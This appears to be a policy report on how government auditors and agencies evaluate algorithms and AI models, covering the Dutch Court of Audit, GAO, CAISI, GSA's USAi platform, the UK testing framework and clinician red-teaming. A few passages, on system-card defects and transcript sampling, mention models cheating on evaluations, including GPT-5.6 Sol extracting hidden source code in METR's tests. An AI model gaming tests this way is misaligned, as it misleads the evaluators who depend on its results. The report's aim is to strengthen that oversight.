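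For its 2022 audit, the Court chose algorithms that agencies were already using, that greatly affected people or businesses, and that it thought most likely to have problems. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report in Dutch, therefore warns against generalizing from the results to the whole government.

| Algorithm's task | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Several failings |
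| Predicting where and when crime is likely | Learning system | Several failings |
| Finding out whether a migrant is already registered | Search | Several failings |
| Assessing claims for pandemic business support | Risk model | Weak IT controls |
| Assessing claims for housing benefit | Decision tree | Weak IT controls |
| Assessing state pension claims | Decision tree | Weak IT controls |
| Assessing medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Met the requirements |
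| Matching traffic offences to addresses | Data matching | Met the requirements |
| Alerting councils to possible errors in welfare payments | Data matching | Met the requirements |

The last three passes are inferred from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), which reports failings at the other six organisations. The Court classed only the photo and crime systems as technically complex, and neither made decisions automatically. Most of the audit therefore covered software simpler than a language model.

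*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, describes how the Court reaches its verdicts. Auditors use documents and interviews to judge whether each control in the framework is effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control means a high remaining risk, although the auditors can lower the risk rating if the context or another safeguard justifies it. They then decide whether the algorithm complies and, if it doesn't, whether to report a formal shortcoming to the minister.

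### The business-support model

The Court studied the business-support model most closely. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency used it to pay firms that lost revenue because of pandemic restrictions. When a firm applied, the model compared the claim with other government records, such as tax returns. If the amount was small and nothing suggested misuse, the model approved the claim without any official looking at it, and the money arrived within five days.

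An official reviewed claims that were large, suspicious or too complex for the model, as well as all later claims from any firm that the agency had caught misusing the scheme. The official could ask the firm for more information before deciding. The auditors learned this from process documents and interviews at the agency and the economics ministry.

The agency fell short in its IT controls. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so someone without permission could have corrupted or lost the data. An auditor can find this kind of problem without knowing machine learning, by comparing a list of user accounts with a list of people who need them.

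To find out how many of the automatic approvals were wrong, officials would have to check a random sample by hand, because process documents can't show this. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the 95% Wilson interval would put the true error rate at no more than about 1.3%. Auditors already sample ordinary payments this way, so it would be an easy extension of their work.

### Who did the work and how they trained

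The Court's teams combine specialists from several fields. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work there, quote the project lead as saying that "not one of the domains has the whole picture". Their article does not give the team's size or its members' training. The Dutch case is therefore better evidence that auditors and technical staff can examine algorithms together than that auditors can learn to do it alone.

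It is also unclear how many hours the work took. The Court published its framework in January 2021 and the nine audits in May 2022, so it applied the method in less than 16 months. It has audited AI every year since, which gives its staff regular practice.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, outlines auditor training in more detail in *Data Science and Analytics in public audit*. It lists three eight-hour modules on data science and machine learning, six modules on AI of up to eight hours each, and a self-paced project. Without the project, the training takes 46 hours, about a third of the time TARA's students spent. Only two hours are on auditing an AI system. That could be enough for someone who has audited IT systems for years, but the list of modules doesn't show what auditors can do afterwards.

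### What happened after the audits

Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that organisations made "significant leaps" in documenting their use of personal data after the audits. This is the Court's view of its own influence, but the crime-prediction system provides an independent check. The Court found in 2022 that the police did not test the system for bias. According to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*, the police kept using it until December 2025 and then gave a different reason for stopping, that it had no clear goals or measurable criteria for success. An auditor with no technical training could have asked about its goals and criteria when the police introduced it nationally in 2017.

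In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. Its report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counted 433 systems, past and present, of which 167 were experimental. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% were in the government's public register of algorithms. Auditing all 433 at a rate of nine a year would take 48 years.

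Auditors therefore need to choose carefully which systems to examine, and the organisations' own risk ratings are a poor guide. In a presentation on the study, van Noordt (2024) quoted one organisation that had labelled its simpler systems "minimal" risk and expected to reclassify some of them later. The Court concluded that organisations had an incentive to choose low ratings.

### The US Government Accountability Office

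GAO, the American counterpart of these offices, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) five months after the Dutch framework. The report sets out practices for governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions that agencies, auditors and outside assessors can use. GAO based them on a forum of experts from government, industry and non-profits, and on interviews with AI specialists and officials from agencies' internal oversight offices.

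GAO's in-house specialists, the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, led the project, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of technology assessments. An audit office can keep technical skills in one place this way and lend them to other auditors. The framework can also help auditors elsewhere ask better questions, but it is unclear how far GAO has trained its own generalists to use it.

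Ariga (2023), GAO's chief data scientist, told a Senate committee that federal agencies were struggling to hire and keep staff with digital skills. This shortage makes in-house technical auditors more valuable but harder to replace. It also affects audited agencies, because Beckstrom's method assumes that someone there understands the model.

### From government algorithms to frontier models

Of the nine systems, the passport-photo system most resembled a frontier model that a ministry buys from a company. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the software without agreeing who was responsible for what, and it could not independently verify that the software judged photos correctly. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

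Suppose the supplier had reported that the software judged 95% of 2,000 photos correctly. The software could have reached that figure while misjudging 30 of 100 photos of people with dark skin and 70 of the other 1,900, which are error rates of 30% and less than 4%. An auditor could see that the supplier's report gave no separate figures for each group. To get those figures, the identity office would need some photos, people to judge them and a way to run the software, but not the supplier's code or training data.

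A ministry can test a frontier model on its own cases in the same way, but it usually has to rely on the developer's system card for information about the model's general abilities and dangers. Riksrevisjonen's auditors ask whether an agency has obtained enough documentation about a supplier's data to know whether the system suits its needs. For a frontier model, the agency often won't have. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also lists inconsistent documentation and a lack of standard tools and metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI.

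A trained auditor could still find a good many faults in a system card.

| Defect | What an auditor would need to find it |
|---|---|
| A score with no number of tasks or attempts | The system card |
| A conclusion much broader than the test behind it | The system card |
| A comparison of models on different harnesses | The system card, if it describes the harnesses |
| Tests of an earlier version of the model | The system card and the supplier's release notes |
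| A scorer that accepts wrong answers | Transcripts of the test |
| Cheating that the developer missed | Transcripts of the test |
| A low score because testers gave the model poor tools or prompts | A new run with better ones |
| Questions that the model saw during training | A new run with unpublished questions |

The last two defects are the hardest to find from documents, because the figures may look normal. Repeating the developer's test exactly would not reveal them either, since it would produce much the same score. Someone has to change the test, and for dangerous capabilities that person needs to be a specialist with access to the model.

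Transcripts are a useful compromise. Auditors already ask for the records behind a summary and choose for themselves which ones to check. If a model had cheated in 5% of its runs, a random sample of 50 transcripts would have a 92% chance of including at least one case. The auditor would still have to recognise it, and someone who can't program would probably miss a model extracting hidden source code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. An audit office can pair the auditor with a data scientist, but it may have no legal power to get the transcripts from a private developer unless the ministry's contract provides for it.

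The auditors' experience of IT controls transfers more easily. A ministry that rents a frontier model still has to know who can see the case files its staff enter, what the system logs and whether the supplier can change the model without warning. Riksrevisjonen already asks agencies that buy AI systems these kinds of questions.

Its framework is less useful for assessing attacks. Riksrevisjonen did not assess security by design in the four AI systems it studied, partly because it judged that none faced new threats specific to AI, such as inputs crafted to fool the model. A public chatbot does face such threats, and auditors would need a red-teamer to find out which attacks work on it.

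## Shared tools and checklists for agency staff: CAISI and the General Services Administration

An audit office can lend its data scientists to any team that needs them, but a government with hundreds of agencies has too few specialists to do the same. A central team can instead build tests that ordinary staff use. The US government is trying this through USAi, a platform where federal agencies can test AI models from several companies before buying any. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buying and shared services for other agencies, launched it in August 2025.

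In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) evaluate AI models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the partners will write guidelines for assessing a model before an agency deploys it and build tools to measure its performance afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The partners promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use to assess AI tools for their own purposes.

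Most of this help from CAISI goes to GSA's own team. A caseworker in a benefits agency would get CAISI's expertise indirectly, as a score or a list of questions to ask.

### What agency staff do themselves

GSA does the standard testing of models on its USAi platform. According to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025), before adding a model, GSA evaluated its safety, such as whether it produces hate speech, tested how well it answers questions, and red-teamed it. Agencies can compare the models' scores, including scores for bias. Each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and GSA can't see how another agency's staff use it. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said that agencies still had to decide for themselves which risks were acceptable.

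| Task | Who does it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and running the standard tests | GSA, with CAISI's advice | Running and designing evaluations |
| Comparing models' scores | Agency staff | Reading evaluations |
| Trying a model on everyday work | Agency staff | Knowledge of the work |
| Writing a test based on the agency's own cases | Agency staff | Knowledge of the work and some skill in design |
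| Accepting or rejecting the risk | Agency managers | Reading evaluations |

Only the fourth task would turn officials into evaluators. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) reports that agencies can create their own tests on the USAi console. It describes USAi as mainly for IT leaders, developers and data teams, so the people best placed to write tests about casework are not the main audience. Under "custom evaluation tools", USAi's *Console* page offers only access to the USAi team's own tests and benchmarks.

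A checklist could help agency staff avoid overestimating the model they choose. Suppose an agency tests six models on the same 100 questions, and each model has a true success rate of 80%. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so if the models' mistakes are unrelated, the highest of the six scores will be about 85% on average, by luck alone. An agency that bought the top-scoring model would expect it to be right 85% of the time, but its true rate would still be 80%. The checklist could include an instruction to test that model again on new questions and use only the second score. Staff could follow this instruction without knowing the statistics behind it.

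Checklists work well for faults that their writers already know about, such as a model marking its own answers, but they can miss others. A GSA checklist written in early 2026 could easily have left out the harness settings that later tripled one model's score on ARC-AGI-3, because few people knew how much those settings mattered. Somebody has to keep revising the list, and the staff who use it won't know when it is out of date.

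### Few results so far

USAi had reached more than 20 agencies by December 2025, when Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedTech it was "too early to tell" what effect USAi was having. A government shutdown soon after the launch had slowed progress. MeriTalk (2026) reported more than 25 agencies in June 2026 and a plan to add 60 by the end of the year.

In February 2026 Whitman said that GSA would publish a report on the first six months, according to Nextgov's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). Neither that report nor any checklist from the partnership with CAISI seems to be public. When the partnership began, GSA did not answer questions about how it was evaluating models at the time, what criteria it would use or whether it would publish the assessments (FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*). An agency that sees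 a bias score without the method behind it can't tell how far to trust the score, which is also the problem with a poor system card.

GSA said at the launch that its dashboards and usage analytics would help staff build their skills. These are the easiest figures for GSA to collect, but they don't measure whether staff can tell a good answer from a bad one. They show how often people use a model and for what, which helps an agency decide whether to pay per user or by the amount of text processed.

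USAi's future is uncertain too. Agencies have used it for free, but GSA planned to start recovering its costs in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. One small agency told GSA that it could not have had such capabilities on its own (GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*), and small agencies are the most likely to drop out if the price is high. Whitman also said in 2025 that he didn't expect agencies to use the platform in the long term, because the market could take over.

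GSA has drafted a contract clause for AI purchases that would give the government the right to run its own evaluations of a supplier's system for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". This would partly solve auditors' problem of getting access. However, the ideological content criterion could lead evaluators to test for political acceptability, which has little to do with whether a model does its job.

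NIST's guidance for people who want to build tests is demanding. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for developing an assessment that suits an organisation's own aims and combines several kinds of test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark question and how much each source of variation contributes to the scores. A government statistician could apply this, but a procurement officer would need someone to turn it into software or a short list of instructions, a job GSA and CAISI have taken on.

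### Sending the questions to NIST

Another part of NIST offers to run the tests itself. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which outsiders can join as data providers or model providers (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST keeps the data from developers and other participants, so no model can have trained on it.

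Agency staff would contribute only what they know. A team of caseworkers could choose difficult cases and agree on the right answers, and NIST would handle the harness, the scoring and the computing. NIST's *FAQs* give this as the main benefit, since precise evaluations need a lot of infrastructure. Choosing the cases still takes skill, because if the caseworkers picked only routine ones, every model would score well and the agency would learn little.

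AITE can't do much for benefits agencies yet. Its first three tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, involve images or video, although NIST plans to add language tasks. AITE will accept very few outside tests in the first of its four phases. NIST also warns against expecting a model's performance on one task to carry over to another, because there are so few datasets. NIST publishes the results, so an agency would have to be willing to have its preferred supplier's performance made public.

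### The UK's testing framework

The UK has given its departments a document instead of a platform. The Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of officials who test software, held a workshop in March 2025 and published a beta version of its AI Testing Framework that June. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) explains that any department can adapt the framework and choose the tests that suit its system and level of risk.

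The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, has 11 principles and 21 qualities to test for, including fairness, security and accessibility. It covers a project from planning to monitoring after launch, and includes examples of what to record. One is a gap between groups in how often the model wrongly rejects people, such as 5% for one group and 9% for another. Another is a gap between the model's scores on its training data and on new data, such as 99% and 85%, which suggests that it has memorised examples.

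The document describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard". This allows for differences between departments, but it leaves much for readers to work out. To test for security, for instance, a team has to know how to attack the connection between its software and the model, or find someone who does. The intended readers include policy advisers and senior managers as well as data scientists and test engineers. The advisers and managers will mostly be asking for evidence that the scientists and engineers produce.

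| | US: USAi with CAISI | UK: AI Testing Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What staff get | Scores, models to try and software for tests | Principles, qualities to test and example measures |
| Who runs the tests | Mostly GSA | The department |
| Main risk | Staff trust a score they don't understand | Departments lack the people to apply it |
| Training needed at first | Little | A good deal, or an experienced test engineer |

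The two approaches would work well together. USAi, the American platform, is more useful to a small agency with no test engineers. The British document is better for getting officials to consider the whole service, because it separates evaluation of the model from testing of everything around it, including the data and the screens people use. A model that scores very well on USAi could still give claimants wrong answers if the software supplied it with last year's benefit rates.

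CDDO's post doesn't report how many departments use the framework or whether it has changed any decisions. Government testers already had the professional habits the framework builds on, so they may be the group with the least to learn. They are also a good choice for training among staff in adjacent technical roles.

### Clinicians as red-teamers

Some faults in AI models are easiest for subject experts to find. The US Defense Department tested this in a pilot with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises red-teaming by people outside the industry. The department announced in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts had tried three language models on two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

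That is about four findings per person, from people the organisers had not chosen for machine learning skills. Clinical knowledge would help with this work. If a summary reads well but leaves out that the patient takes a blood thinner, a doctor will probably see the danger, while an engineer may think the summary is good. A doctor also knows what a tired colleague would type at the end of a shift, and can use that to write more realistic test prompts than a software team would.

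The total counts possible faults, so some may be duplicates or trivial, and no group of engineers did the same work for comparison. Humane Intelligence also supplied what the clinicians lacked by setting up and structuring the exercise. The pilot is evidence that subject experts can find failures when specialists organise the work, and arranging this is much cheaper than training doctors as evaluators.

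Future Ethics reports in *Partnership for Public Service Event* (2026) that its founder, Adrianna Tan, who worked on the pilot, discussed it with staff from Colorado's digital service and GAO. The organisation argues that this kind of testing uncovers failures that might otherwise be discovered only when they harm someone.

A benefits agency could run a small version in an afternoon, with twenty caseworkers trying to get wrong advice out of a chatbot. One technical colleague would need to record the prompts so that the agency could repeat the successful ones whenever the supplier changed the model.

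### Twelve hours of red-teaming and 250,000 trainees

Training companies now sell officials courses that are much shorter than any of the programmes that retrained soldiers or data scientists. Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance Course (Self-Paced)* takes 12 hours and costs $1,049, including support from an expert. The school says the course teaches officials to attack an AI system and then gather proof that the system is "trustworthy enough to use".

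That wording slightly misdescribes the job, since an evaluator who sets out to prove that a system is trustworthy is likely to conclude that it is. Twelve hours is enough to learn the common types of attack and try a few, but it is about a third of the time that TARA's part-time students, who could already program, spent on evaluations. The course might suit someone who commissions red-teaming and reads the reports, but an agency shouldn't assign her to do the red-teaming just because she has a certificate.

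InnovateUS, which trains public servants, works on a far larger scale. It has trained more than 250,000 people in AI, human-centred design and data analysis, including 32,981 in Washington, DC, 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio. Its research arm published its first report in October 2026. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, an article on the report, calls the findings on confidence after training encouraging, but says the training's effect on everyday work and services is still an open question.

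Confidence is a weak measure here, as it is in ARENA's surveys. Reboot Democracy also cites a Pennsylvania pilot in which 175 state employees reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used ChatGPT. Users are poor judges of time saved, and their estimates leave out any time colleagues may have spent correcting the results.

InnovateUS mostly teaches people to use AI in their work, so it is unlikely to produce evaluators. But it could test whether training helps officials notice mistakes on a larger scale than small courses can. If it gave just 1% of its trainees a short chatbot-written text with one serious error, both before and after the course, it would have results for 2,500 people.

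### Can AI tools replace some of the skill?

Supporters of shared tools hope that AI will do much of the technical work. AI assistants can already write code for a simple test and look through the logs for problems. If this works, a generalist could ask for a test in plain English and go straight to reading the results.

It is reasonable to hope that AI can help novices with the mechanical part of running an evaluation. Whether it can help with judgement is much less certain, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether novices evaluate models better with AI help. Research on "novice uplift" usually measures instead how much a model helps an untrained person do something dangerous.

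FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such project. Scale AI, which sells testing services, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain by using a language model, but the results reported so far come from testing the models without novices. About 30 leading models were right roughly half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it.

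Experts wrote DualChem's questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. An official who asked a chatbot to write or mark a similar test would be relying on a model that gets a third or more of such questions wrong, and she would have no way of knowing which ones. She might do very well using a chatbot for a test about office hours and application forms, because she could check every answer herself.

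Someone must still notice when a result is wrong, and people who know their subject can miss it. Reboot Democracy describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who used ChatGPT to help draft a report for a children's court and did not notice that the chatbot had played down signs of danger to the child. The worker had no training in AI and was trying to finish a report, so a tester looking for errors would probably have done better. But the worker knew the subject and had a strong reason to care about the answer.

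Automated checking also leaves the hardest cases to people. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a real fault, such as cheating. If it catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound transcripts, it will report 18 real faults and 49 false alarms, and miss two faults. The evaluator then has 67 transcripts to read instead of 1,000, but nearly three-quarters of the warnings are wrong, and identifying the false alarms takes the skill that the tool was supposed to replace.

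A government could test the idea in a small trial by asking officials to find the fault in a finished evaluation and letting a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. If the assistant raised the share who found the fault from 50% to 75%, a trial with about 60 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A small centre and a shrinking workforce

Shared tools depend on the few people at CAISI who build them. In 2026 the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. That would pay for about 45 specialists if each cost as much as UK AISI's best-paid staff, leaving nothing for computing. No official headcount seems to be public, but AP calls the centre "tiny" and reports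 departures.

CAISI also lacks a permanent leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Some observers think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that politics will affect its findings.

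CAISI's staffing plan has relied on outsiders. NIST's December 2025 notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, invited AI experts to join through federal hiring, as guest researchers or under other arrangements. Recruiting them is hard, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* attributes to federal hiring rules. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that federal pay is capped at around $250,000. By the end of September 2026, neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the team that writes guidelines for agencies was hiring, according to NIST. GSA's checklists presumably depend on the second team.

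Career officials can still learn from CAISI directly. In May 2026 NIST said that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations of models, including versions with reduced safeguards that companies supply for testing. They also give feedback through TRAINS, a national security taskforce of experts from several agencies. Taking part is close to the immersion among practitioners that Collins and Evans think necessary, and it may teach an official more than any checklist. But it is open to people who already test models for security agencies, and a benefits caseworker is unlikely to get a place.

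The bigger problem for ordinary agencies is that CAISI has stopped publishing its results, which staff could use without knowing how to test a model themselves. In June 2026 a senator wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop releasing its findings (Office of Senator Budd (2026)), and AP confirmed in November that it had stopped. CAISI's home page still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, among its latest news. GSA may still get results privately, but other officials and the public can no longer check them.

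Federal News Network's late-October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise. Figures for the whole federal workforce support its concern. According to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*, the director of the Office of Personnel Management said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left the government that year and about 68,000 had joined, a net loss of about 249,000.

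Most of those people had nothing to do with AI, and the total doesn't show how many data scientists or test engineers left. But many took buyouts or early retirement, and early retirement removes long-serving officials in particular. An agency that has lost its most experienced caseworkers can still compare models' scores in USAi, but it will find it harder to write 100 difficult cases with the right answers, or to notice that a fluent reply relies on a rule that changed two years ago.
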